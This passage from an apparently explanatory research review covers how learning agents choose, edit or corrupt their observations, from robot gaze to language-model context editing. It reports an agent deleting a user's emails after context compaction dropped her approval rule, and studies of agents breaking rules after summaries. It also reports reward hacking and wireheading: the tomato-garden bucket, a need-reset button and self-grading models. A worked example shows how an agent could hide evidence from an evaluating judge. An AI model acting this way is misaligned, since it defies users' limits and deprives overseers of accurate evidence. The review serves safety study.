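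This is strong evidence that the other robot looked around because it needed information. Both robots could move their cameras freely and without penalty. If purposeful camera movement were a side effect of the network or of having a motor, both should have learned it, but only the robot that needed information did. The robot with the map trained for 400 million steps instead of 900 million because it reached its final performance sooner, but more training would have given it no new reason to use the camera.

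The success rate alone would have hidden this, because the robot with the idle camera reached the goal more often than the other three. But if the map failed after training, that robot would have to rely on a camera it had never learned to use.

### Scoring an eye by the hand's accuracy

A robot arm makes the reward harder to define, because physical tasks such as putting a towel in a bucket are difficult to score automatically. Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, used recordings of people doing the task. A person steered the arm while a 360-degree camera filmed from the place where the robot's swivelling eye would later sit. Software could then produce the view that the eye would have had in any direction. Training repeats a loop:

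1. The eye's policy chooses where to look during a replay of the recording.
2. The hand's network receives the resulting views and the positions of the arm's joints, and predicts the arm's next movements.
3. The hand's network learns to match the recorded movements, a method called behaviour cloning.
4. The eye's reward is higher the closer the gripper's predicted path is to the recorded path.

The eye learned to search for the towel, watch it during the grasp and then turn to the bucket, although nobody showed it where to look.

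The arm in the recording moves the same way wherever the eye points, so the eye cannot change the correct answer. A new view can therefore raise the reward only by helping the hand's network predict that answer.

Suppose the hand instead had to predict where a detector would place the towel, and the detector used the eye's own view. The eye could then get a perfect score by pointing at a blank wall, because the detector would report no towel and the hand would predict the same. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent used its delusion box similarly, to make its observations easy to predict.

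A robot trained on fixed recordings can still learn some shortcuts. In the towel task, the robot sometimes looked left, saw no towel and grasped at an average position on the right without checking. Kerr and colleagues call this "blind grasping" and attribute it to having few recordings with the towel near the edges of the workspace. The guess was often right in the recordings, so the reward didn't penalize it enough.

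A movable eye was also not always the best camera. When an eraser was in plain view of a camera on the robot's wrist, the robot picked it up and placed it on a shelf in every trial with the wrist camera and in 60% of trials with the eye. When somebody moved the shelf partway through, the robot succeeded in every trial with the eye but in 10% with the wrist camera, because the wrist camera couldn't search while the arm was busy.

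Kerr and colleagues also tried a looking reward, but only before the main training, to teach the eye to centre named objects in its view. The robot succeeded in 72.2% of towel trials with this stage and 62.1% without it. The margins of error are 13 and 14 points, so the benefit is uncertain. The idea is still promising, because the eye gets early feedback and the main training can correct a poor guess about what is worth seeing.

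Hari, Kerr and colleagues (2026) built the successor, *EyeRobot 2.0*, around this division. Its camera is a fixed pair of lenses, and software imitates two turning eyes by warping and cropping the images. In the first stage of training, the reward increases as the point of gaze gets closer to a named object. The second stage freezes that skill and trains a small network, the target selector, to choose which object to look at. The selector's reward again depends on how well the hand's predictions match the recordings.

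The hand's network is now part of the eye's evaluator, but the eye's reward never adjusts the hand's network directly. The hand's network learns only from the recordings, although the eye still chooses the views it learns from.

On seven physical tasks, such as capping a marker and inserting a straw into a lid, the system succeeded in about 67% of trials. A policy with the same fixed cameras but no gaze succeeded in 27%, and one with an ordinary camera view plus wrist cameras succeeded in 52%. The system's lead over the wrist-camera policy was largest when the held object blocked the wrist cameras' view. In those cases the system succeeded in 48% of trials and the wrist-camera policy in 22%.

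These figures overstate the effect of gaze alone, because the system also saw the centre of its gaze in finer detail than its rivals did and described the hand's movements relative to the point of gaze. Without the finer detail, success on the physical tasks fell to 46.5%. In simulation, a version that looked around but described movements in ordinary room coordinates did no better than one without gaze, so much of the advantage there came from combining gaze with gaze-centred movement.

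A robot can also learn where to look without a reward, by copying people. In *Vision in Action* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), people steered a two-armed robot while wearing a headset that showed them only what the robot's head camera recorded. The robot learned to imitate their head and arm movements. It outperformed a setup with fixed chest and wrist cameras by 45% in success rate. Adding wrist views to the moving head camera lowered the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. The extra views took no information away, and an ideal learner could have ignored them, so the drop came from how the robot learned. With imitation, the designer doesn't have to decide how much to penalize each glance, but the robot can learn only the ways of looking that its teachers used.

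### Attention inside a network

The eyes of *EyeRobot 2.0* are software, so pointing them means selecting parts of an image that the system already has. Mnih, Heess, Graves and Kavukcuoglu had already trained a network to do this in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014). The network received an image only as a series of small glimpses, and after each one it updated its memory and chose where to look next. It learned these choices through reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer.

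Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, evolved agents with a much narrower view. The agents played two video games, one about driving a car around a track and one about dodging fireballs. At each step, an agent cuts the screen into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 pixels square, and lists their colours in a table X with one row per patch. It then computes

A = softmax((X·W_k)(X·W_q)ᵀ / √147),

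where W_k and W_q are small tables of evolved numbers and 147 is the number of colour values in a patch. The softmax makes each row of A add up to 1, so each patch in effect has one vote to divide among all the patches. The agent adds up the votes, keeps the ten patches with the most and discards the rest.

The part of the agent that steers receives only the positions of those ten patches on the screen, not their contents. This works because the selection depends on what the patches contain. If the selected patches usually show the edge of the road, their positions are enough to locate the road.

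Ordinary training follows smooth slopes in the score, but keeping only the top ten of a ranking creates no such slope, so Tang and colleagues used CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that also designed the eyes in *What if Eye...?*. The agents averaged 914 points at driving, where 900 counts as solving the game, and 1,125 at dodging, where the threshold is 750. They had 3,667 adjustable numbers, while one rival agent had more than 4.7 million.

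Ignoring most of the screen also made the agents robust to some visual changes. When Tang and colleagues added black bars to the sides of the driving game, their agent still scored 900, while the score of an agent that had learned to compress and reconstruct the whole image fell from 901 to 166. But these changes suited the design because they left the important parts of the screen alone. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane beside the real one, their agent crossed over and drove on it.

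The agent also failed when random noise replaced the grass, scoring −58. New agents trained with the noise scored 577, although they attended only to the noise, not the road. Tang and colleagues call this a "noise-avoiding policy", which suggests that the agents used the noise to tell where the road was not. Attending to more patches raised the score, to 660 with twenty. An accurate picture of what an agent attends to can therefore still mislead people about how the agent works.

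*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) narrows the selection further. Its method groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions and describes each region by eleven numbers, such as its size, shape and colour. The agent selects one region and passes only the position of its centre to the steering network. That network gets no information about whether the region is grass or road, so the selector and the steering network must evolve together until the selection is consistent. This agent matched or exceeded the patch-based one with 62% fewer adjustable numbers. Pinto and Tavares reran the older method with the same reduced amount of computation to make the comparison fair.

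*Gaze on the Prize* (2025) applies the idea to standard reinforcement learning. It uses differences in the rewards an agent later collects to teach its visual network where to attend, so nobody has to label the important parts of the image.

### When each observation has a price

The quadruped loses only time when it glances at something. Other agents incur a penalty for each measurement or can make only a few, so they must also decide when to stop measuring.

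The cleaning robot can illustrate this. Suppose its only camera is the one that is right 80% of the time, and each reading deducts 0.052 from its score. One reading raises its best average score from 0.70 to 0.75, but the deduction leaves 0.698. Always taking two readings raises the score to 0.782, but the deductions leave 0.678. The robot does better if it takes a second reading only when the first reports a clean room, since after a report of dirt it will clean whatever the second reading shows. It still reaches 0.782 but takes only 1.5 readings on average, which leaves 0.704, slightly better than never looking. A robot that judged each reading by its immediate benefit would not have taken the first one.

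Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin (2026), in *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits*, study sensors that can make a limited number of measurements and choose each one in light of the results so far. They optimize the physical sensor together with the rule for using it. For any given sensor,

V(fixed schedule) ≤ V(adaptive policy) ≤ V(clairvoyant),

where V is the best average score and the clairvoyant already knows the answer and picks the ideal measurements for it. A designer might try to save effort by choosing the sensor with the largest gap between the clairvoyant and the fixed schedule, since that gap limits how much adapting could gain. In a radar example, the sensor chosen this way had 2.8 times less attainable value than the best one. Its gap was large because the clairvoyant did extremely well with it, and a real policy could capture only a small part of that advantage.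 As with the drone's coverage bonus, a measure of potential information was a poor guide to what the agent could use.

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) withheld observations at random instead of letting the optimizer choose them, a method they call observational dropout. At each step, the agent sees the real world with probability p. Otherwise, it sees a substitute that an internal model produces from the previous observation and action. The policy gets no signal indicating which of the two it is receiving. Training adjusts both the policy and the model to increase reward, and the objective doesn't include prediction accuracy.

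In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole hinged to a moving cart and keep it balanced. It succeeded when it saw only 10% of the frames, and it succeeded about half the time when it saw 5%. In the driving game, it could get around the track with 70% of the frames missing. The models had learned to fill the gaps, but only as well as the task required. The model of the pole was useful for the difficult upward swing but put the balance point at a slight tilt. In a simple grid world, a typical model learned what happens when the agent moves down or right, but little about the other directions.

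To test the models, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside them and then tried those policies on the real pole. This worked more often with models from agents that had seen few real frames. When an agent could look often, its model never learned how the pole moves, because the policy didn't need the model. The quadruped's camera went unused for the same reason. In both experiments, the researchers changed how much the agent needed a skill and kept the reward the same, so the results are good evidence that the need for information caused the learning.

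The reward always came from the real cart and pole, even when the policy was seeing the model's output. If the evaluator had used that output instead, the model could have obtained the maximum reward by showing an upright pole at every step, as a delusion box would. None of the agents in these experiments could raise their reward this way. Pointing a camera elsewhere did not move the quadruped's goal or change the recorded arm movements, and attending to a different patch did not increase the track the car had covered. Even the bonuses for looking rewarded real views of real places. Agents in this position have a reason to look where it helps, but we can't infer from their behaviour what they would do if a false view earned a higher reward.

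## Language-model agents that edit what they will read next

A language-model agent observes the world as text. If developers give it the tools, it can delete or rewrite its old observations, unlike the quadruped, whose maps faded at fixed rates.

### Why long tasks overflow the window

At each step, the software around the model, called the harness, sends it the whole record: the task, the agent's earlier reasoning and commands, and every result. This record has to fit in the context window, the largest input the model can take. Because the model rereads the growing record at every step, a task with twice as many steps takes about four times as much reading, as Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReFold*. They cite an analysis of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which the 7.8% of agent sessions that grew long enough for the harness to shorten the record used 44.2% of all tokens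 (the word fragments that models read and write).

The usual remedy is compaction. When the record nears the limit, the harness prompts the model to summarize its work, then replaces the record with the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) emphasizes that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model.

Deleting text can help a language model even when its context window still has room, because models use long inputs poorly and their accuracy can fall well before the window is full. By Good's theorem, an ideal reader would never expect to do worse by keeping everything.

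### Memory as Action

In ordinary compaction, a fixed rule decides when to shorten the record. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, made editing one of the agent's own actions. Their agent searches for information to answer questions. Its record H_t is a list of entries z_i, each with an action, its result and an ID. An ordinary action adds an entry. An edit names a set I of IDs to delete and includes a note, which gives

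H_{t+1} = {z_i in H_t whose ID is not in I} + the edit and its note.

The agent chooses its next action after reading H_{t+1}, so one edit changes all its later observations. In one run, the agent was looking for the unseen announcer of the quiz show *University Challenge*. It deleted eight entries in which it had found only the show's visible hosts and wrote a note to search for Roger Tilling next.

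Editing complicates training. Reinforcement learning makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely, which requires the training program to recompute how likely each action was, given what the agent had read. Normally, that is the text before the action. But suppose the agent reads a search result at step 3, relies on it at step 10 and deletes it at step 12. The final record lacks the text that step 10 relied on. If the program puts the text back, it calculates the likelihood of step 13 as if the agent could still read it. Hiding the deleted text from step 13 onwards doesn't solve this, because the model's internal representations of steps 4 to 12 already carry information from it.

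The solution is to split the run at each edit. A run with K edits becomes K + 1 segments, each beginning with the exact context the agent had at that point. In the example, steps 1 to 12 form one segment and the later steps form another. Within a segment the text only grows, so standard training works.

Each run receives one reward R at the end: 1 for a correct answer, −0.1 for exceeding 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps, and 0 otherwise. The program samples five runs of the same task and calculates for each

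A = (R − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

When A is positive, a run's actions become more likely. Every segment of a run gets the same A, so an edit gets credit for a success whether or not it contributed.

The agent also needed examples before this training could work. Even strong models such as OpenAI's o3 ignored the editing tool, used it repeatedly or lost track of the task after an edit. Zhang, Shu and colleagues therefore prompted another model to edit at suitable moments, kept 930 runs with correct answers as examples and removed the prompts from them.

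On tasks that combined two to eight questions, the trained model, which has 14 billion parameters, answered 59.1% correctly. A model of the same size that had the same training but could not edit scored 51.4%. The gap was widest on eight-question tasks, at 54.3% against 39.3%, although neither model had trained on more than three questions at once. Letting the agent choose when to edit mattered less, since a version that had to edit every five turns still scored 58.2%. A model more than 16 times larger, which kept its full record, scored 53.1%, and the editing model's average context was 51% shorter than the larger model's. But the larger model had not had the same training, and it did better on the two hardest single-question benchmarks.

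Deletion is permanent in this system, and Zhang, Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may discard a detail it needs later. The agent can also mislead itself. In one failed run, it was looking for an American actress born in 1956 who had recorded the song "Something There". Its searches found nobody, so it deleted them and wrote a note concluding that the answer must be Toni Braxton. It then confidently gave that answer. The false note brought the agent no reward, unlike the output of a delusion box, because the evaluator had its own copy of the correct answer.

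### Three designs from autumn 2026

Three later systems also train each action on the context the agent had when it acted, but they differ in what the agent can change.

*Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the most freedom. The harness mirrors the context in a file, which the agent can edit with ordinary shell commands. The paper describes this access as unrestricted and makes no exception for the user's request or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Deleted text is gone unless the agent saved a copy, which it can learn to do from one sentence in the prompt. Some agents found elaborate uses for the file. One maintained a scoreboard of its subagents through 163 edits while its context stayed between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.

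Training rewards success, with an extra term for successful runs that used less computation:

A_eff = (c̄ − c) / c̄, limited to between −1 and 1,

where c is the run's computing cost and c̄ is the average cost of the successful runs on the same task. Shao and colleagues chose not to reward the amount of text deleted, because an agent could then profit from throwing away important information. Training raised a small model's accuracy on a research benchmark from 28.8% to 42.5%. The same model with ordinary summaries improved from 34.7% to 42.1%. Free editing therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy after training, but it used 39% less computation.

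Deletion in this system can also be incomplete. To save computation, an optional serving method reuses the model's stored representations of the text after a deleted passage. The model computed them while the passage was still there, so the passage can still influence the agent after it is gone from the file. *Memory as Action* splits runs to avoid this same leftover influence.

*Editing as Language* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Native Context Editing, which adds special tokens to the model's vocabulary for dropping a block of text, rewriting it or appending a note. The agent can edit tool results, its notes and the user's task, but not the system prompt or its own past actions. None of the three operations restores a dropped block, though the agent can sometimes run the original command again.

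The model learns without reward, by imitating edits that two teacher models added to nearly 180,000 recorded runs. The first teacher reads a complete run and releases a block for editing only if it can cite the event that ended the block's use. An automatic check delays the release if a rare string from the block, such as a file path, appears in a later action. The second teacher writes the edits, seeing only the run so far. Across four programming benchmarks, one model's average success rate rose from 48.3% with ordinary compaction to 53.9%, with 36% fewer tokens. A model that learned to make the same edits through ordinary tool calls scored 47.3%.

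The release check works better for evidence than for prohibitions. When an agent uses a file path, it types the path, which gives the check a later string to find. Obeying "don't touch the payments folder" may leave no such string, so whether the restriction is retained then depends on the teachers' judgement.

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens while holding at most 20,000 in context. The agent writes notes as it goes. When the window fills up, or the agent asks for a restart, the harness keeps the task, the tool instructions and the saved notes, subject to limits on their number and length. The agent loses everything else, though it can search the book again. The reward is

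R = λ_F · F + F · (Y + λ_M · M + λ_C · [1 − (Y − p)²]).

Y is 1 for a correct answer, p is the agent's stated confidence, and the λs are weights. F is 1 if the answer is readable and a screen detects no attempt to trick the judge. M is 1 if the notes obey certain rules. For example, every window but the last must contain a note, and no two notes may be nearly identical. The rules don't cover whether the notes are true or complete, so M is a designer's guess about useful behaviour, like the drone's coverage bonus.

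Accuracy rose from 36.9% to 67.8%. A model about 100 times larger, with the whole book in its context, reached 74.3% at more than 26 times the cost.

An agent's context can be edited without permanently losing information. In ReFold, the harness keeps the full record and shortens only the copy that the model reads. It replaces repeated or finished steps with short notes, and the agent can restore any of the original steps with a command. Su and colleagues report that this reduces token use by a factor of up to 2.5 with no drop in task success.

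### Instructions lost in summaries

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue had told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval before acting. In an explanation quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, she said her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

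*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a message that told it to continue but didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the restriction on deletions. Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so having the rule in context helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

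In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as not sending email outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in the full context, but after one compaction of the context into a summary, the models broke rules in 30% of trials. The violation rate depended more on the summary than on the agent. GLM-5.1 agents broke the rule in 7% of trials with summaries by GLM-5.1 and in 53% with summaries by a DeepSeek model. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and longer ones caused fewer violations.

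The rule's location also mattered. In a test of three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved, but raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user. Locking the system prompt, as in Native Context Editing, therefore does not protect a user instruction like Yue's.

Benchmark scores can fail to reflect such losses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. On average, the first compaction summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the summary prompt included a request for constraints. Yet compacting more often did not measurably change the scores of two of the models. An agent can recover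 its goal and progress from its files, but the rules existed only in its context. The agents began cheating before the first compaction, so lost rules do not explain why they started.

Files also can't help with a decision the agent has not yet acted on. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent whose first compaction came before it had built anything. The agent lost an earlier decision, which changed its behaviour.

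In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, the summaries kept 81% of instructions, compared with only 17% in a larger test by Wang and colleagues. The larger test mostly used smaller models and placed a single restriction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. Salle and colleagues also counted descriptions of the product, which are easier to preserve. The rate therefore depends heavily on the setting, but both studies found that summaries were especially likely to drop instructions about how to work.

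Handling restrictions separately helps preserve them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, over 90% of restrictions survived when a small model copied them into their own list. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that a method prioritizing constraints kept 95% of them at a compression level where a general-purpose compressor kept 18%.

### A harmful edit that earns more reward

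These studies tested existing models, so they don't show whether training on a task reward would make such losses more common, though a constructed example shows how it could.

A user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass without changing anything in the payments folder, where the easiest fix is. After a long search, the agent deletes most of its record and writes a note. The note format in *Memory as Action* has fields for the objective, findings, next step and assumptions, but none for restrictions.

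Suppose the training program samples five runs. In three, the note keeps the restriction. The agent finds a harder fix elsewhere and succeeds in one of these, and fails in the other two. In the last two runs, the note omits the restriction, and the agent changes the payments folder and passes the test. The evaluator only runs the test, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each successful run gets A = +0.82 and each failure gets −1.22. The edits that dropped the restriction receive +0.82, while those that kept it average −0.54.

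Training makes the omission more likely even if the agent never intended to escape the rule, just as selection favoured Ofria's organisms though none of them understood the test. The fault is that the score measures only half of what the user requested. This is not reward-input manipulation, because the test really does pass and the edit raises the score only through what the agent does next.

### What the evaluator reads

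Suppose the developer adds a judge that reads the agent's record and deducts 1 for a broken instruction. If the judge reads the edited record, it finds no restriction in the two offending runs and deducts nothing. The edit can then work as reward-input manipulation, because it removes evidence from the judge's input. An agent could also add false evidence, such as a note that the user had approved the change.

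If the judge reads the full record instead, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The edits that dropped the restriction now receive −0.5, and those that kept it average +0.33. A judge that reads only the final answer can't be misled by an edited record, but it also can't detect whether the agent broke a restriction along the way.

| System | What the evaluator reads |
|---|---|
| *Memory as Action* | Final answer, context length and number of steps |
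| *Context Language Models* | In training, the outcome and computing cost; in one diagnostic test, the edited context |
| Native Context Editing | No reward in training; task success on the benchmarks |
| *MEMENTO* | Final answer, stated confidence and the form of the notes |

In *Memory as Action*, an agent can raise its reward directly by deleting text, which avoids the penalty for a long context. The designers intended this, and deleting text cannot make a wrong answer count as correct. Shao and colleagues specify an outcome reward for each training run, but they don't say whether its grader reads anything besides the final result.

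The diagnostic test ContextBench shows that an evaluator can sometimes safely rely on a record that the agent has edited. One of its tasks counts how many marked lines remain word for word in the agent's final context. The agent controls that context, but the evaluator compares it with the original lines, so an invented line earns no credit. The danger is greater when the edited record is the evaluator's only evidence of what the user asked for or what the agent did.

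In *MEMENTO*, an agent could satisfy the rules for notes by writing varied but useless ones, though it would probably answer fewer questions correctly. The judge read only the final answer, but Zhang, Hwang and colleagues still saw frequent reward hacking against it in early experiments, so they added the screen and used a different judge for the final evaluation.

All four systems report accuracy or task success as their main result, and none measures whether an agent still obeys a restriction after an edit. A judge could check this during training without much extra record-keeping, because training on edited runs already requires the program to save what the agent read before each edit, including the instructions it later deleted.

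## Experiments in which agents can alter what the reward reads

In most of the experiments so far, a false view of the world could not have raised the agent's score, but other researchers have built environments where it can. These environments usually have an observed reward, which the agent learns to maximize, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. A large gap between the two can mean that the agent has changed what the evaluator reads, but an ordinary loophole in the rules can also cause one.

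### The tomato garden

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) contains the best-known example, a small garden in which an agent waters tomato plants by stepping on them. At every step, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The observed reward depends on how many plants look watered to the agent, and the hidden reward depends on how many really are. One square has a bucket that covers the agent's head while it stands there, so every plant looks watered even as the plants keep drying out.

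The agent and the evaluator see the same thing here, as they did when the cleaning robot's camera set its reward. That robot also needed its camera to dock at the charger, but the gardener needs its view only for watering, so it gets the highest observed reward by going to the bucket and staying there.

Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. Ring and Orseau predicted this for an ideal agent in their analysis of the delusion box, and the experiment shows that ordinary learning algorithms can find the same policy, at least in a garden this small.

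Leike and colleagues deliberately designed the test so that the agent receives only the observed reward. The agent therefore can't know that the bucket is a cheat and not, say, a switch that turns on a sprinkler. This may seem unfair, but they reply that real designers also make mistakes in their rewards. They add that such mistakes don't correct themselves. A robot that keeps falling over loses reward and so has a reason to improve, but an agent has no reason to correct an error that increases its reward.

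In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) found the same behaviour in a simulated cleaning robot that could either remove dirt or hide it from a cheap sensor. A standard deep Q-network, trained only on the sensor's reward, earned close to the maximum observed reward and never achieved the real objective.

### The same garden for language models

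*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the garden and eight related environments into text. At each step, a language model read a grid of symbols and its last four observations and actions, then chose a direction. Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table gives their average scores in the garden.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
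|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

The agent's view is accurate everywhere except on the bucket square, so the observed reward can exceed the hidden reward only if the agent spends time there. GPT-5-mini's observed score stayed between 13.11 and 13.44 across all five seeds, which suggests that it visited the bucket regularly rather than occasionally. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed and hidden scores were identical for every seed, so it apparently never used the bucket. It may simply never have walked there, so this result doesn't show that it recognized the bucket as a cheat.

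GPT-5-mini's gap is weak evidence of deliberate tampering, because the prompts contained only the grid, the symbol for the model's position and the four possible moves. Çağatan and Zhao left out the goal and the reward to keep the models from simply recalling a well-known environment and the behaviour expected in it. GPT-5-mini therefore had no stated reason to water tomatoes or to make them look watered. It may have mistaken the bucket for a destination. Qwen3-235B-Thinking made a similar mistake in another environment, where it walked onto a square that can switch the agent off and concluded that it had picked up an item.

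GPT-5-mini also fell far short of the maximum observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that maximum at about 55, based on the original environment. Episodes there lasted 100 steps, so the limit here was perhaps half that, or about twice what GPT-5-mini earned. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Telling the models the goal would make the test more informative, but Çağatan and Zhao did so only in a boat race. There, the agent earns reward for entering arrow squares clockwise, so it can move back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

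They also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but not in the garden. Two of the four training environments had a separate hidden reward: the boat race, and a maze with a forbidden shortcut that lowers the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. In both, training opened a gap between the observed and hidden rewards. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. But the agents' observations stayed accurate in both environments, so these runs show that training can teach a language model to exploit a badly written rule, but not whether it would learn to use the bucket.

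### A button that relieves every need

The gardener abandons its task because the bucket gives it more reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), Metoyer studied agents that could tamper with their reward but would score higher if they also did the task.

The agents had to solve small mazes. In DoorKey, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Solving a maze quickly earned a reward close to 1. Each agent also had three artificial needs:

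- The explore need fell by 0.1 whenever the agent saw a view that was new in that episode.
- The grasp need fell to zero when the agent picked something up.
- The open need fell to zero when the agent opened a door.

Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. Metoyer combined them into a total drive,

D = explore² + grasp² + open²,

and rewarded the agent for reducing it:

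relief reward at step t = D_t − D_{t+1}.

At the start, D is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the agent picks up the key straight away, the grasp need falls from 0.5 to 0 and the agent receives a reward of 0.25. When the needs grow, D rises and the agent loses reward.

Metoyer then turned an action that normally does nothing in these mazes into a button that resets all three needs to zero. The policy and the reward function both take the needs as input, so pressing the button changes both inputs. Pressing it at the very start yields the full 0.75.

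The agent cannot collect that amount twice. Over an episode of T steps, the relief rewards add up to

(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D_0 − D_T,

because everything in between cancels. D_T can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D_0, which is 0.75. The button makes no difference to this proof, since all it does is set D to zero. Suppose each need grows by 1/160 per step and the agent does nothing else to relieve them. Ten steps after a press, D is back up to about 0.012. A second press then pays 0.012, which is exactly what the agent lost while its needs were growing. The limit also holds if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

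The button made most runs fail, even though designers might expect a reward with such a low ceiling to be safe. In DoorKey, only 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, all 20 runs succeeded without the button and none did with it. A run counted as successful if the agent solved at least 90% of its mazes in the last tenth of training.

The needs helped until the agent could reset them. In one DoorKey setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, and 20 of 20 succeeded when Metoyer added the needs. When the agent also had a button that reset the needs, 1 of 20 runs succeeded.

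### Why this was a failure of learning

An agent that never solves the maze earns at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. Metoyer calculated the return of good routes on 200 layouts of each maze, and an agent that pressed the button once or twice and took the shortest route earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The best policy therefore includes tampering as well as solving the maze. This calculation assumes an agent that sees the whole maze, while the trained agents saw only part of it.

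When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they earned only about 0.7. Their behaviour was close to random, and they had not become fixated on the button. Their entropy (a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices) was between 1.84 and 1.94, where 1.95 would mean that all seven actions were equally likely. When the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button in 6 to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17% of episodes.

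Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the frequent small rewards for pressing the button may outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode of 640 steps, which keeps its needs low and lets it collect most of the 0.75 without having learned anything. The training logs are consistent with this explanation. Of the 80 DoorKey agents with a button, 79 reached the goal at least once, but only two of them learned to solve the maze reliably. Of the other 77, only 7 showed signs of having partly learned the task before losing it. A small penalty for each press was enough to restore learning.

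Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. The main predictions held, and the button reduced the number of solved mazes in both tasks. This drop is well supported, but its cause is still uncertain because the failed predictions were mostly about how and why agents go wrong. For example, Metoyer expected some agents in KeyCorridor to keep picking up and dropping the key to relieve the grasp need, as some had in DoorKey. Almost all of them stopped doing this during training. By the end, only 1 agent in 80 still averaged more than five pick-ups per episode, and it also solved the maze. Metoyer also predicted that agents would learn to solve the maze and then get worse at it, which did not happen.

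Metoyer used only one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout, so it is also uncertain how far the result extends. One of those settings encourages random behaviour, and changing it might greatly affect policies that were already close to random.

### When the agent has to find the button

Metoyer's agents could hardly avoid the button, because it was one of only seven actions. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an exploit that is harder to find. A simulated robot has to reach a target, and moving into a certain region has the same effect as holding down a button that tampers with the reward. Random movements are very unlikely to reveal this. But when the target in one of the training episodes was inside the region, the learning algorithm, TD3, consistently found the exploit. The task itself had led the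 robot there, so the low chance of finding the region through random exploration is not much protection.

A second test imitates a fault in real legged robots, where hard footfalls overload the motion sensor and make the robot seem faster than it is. If the robot moves fast enough and hits the ground hard enough, its reward increases by ten times the contact force. Robots trained with this bonus did worse on the uncorrupted reward than robots trained without it. The test adds the bonus directly to the reward instead of simulating the sensor, so it shows the consequences of such a fault but not how a robot might discover it through its own senses.

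### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) removed the separate evaluator. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves and neglected food.

Africa and Ting compared three conditions:

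- In Control, an external grader sets the reward, and the model only answers.
- In Honest, the model answers and then grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward still comes from the external grader.
- In Selfgrade, the model does the same two steps, but its own grade is the reward.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained on three tasks for 500 rounds each. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

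Africa and Ting first prove that tampering is the best policy if it always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most some lower amount r. Let γ be the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. An agent that tampers at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

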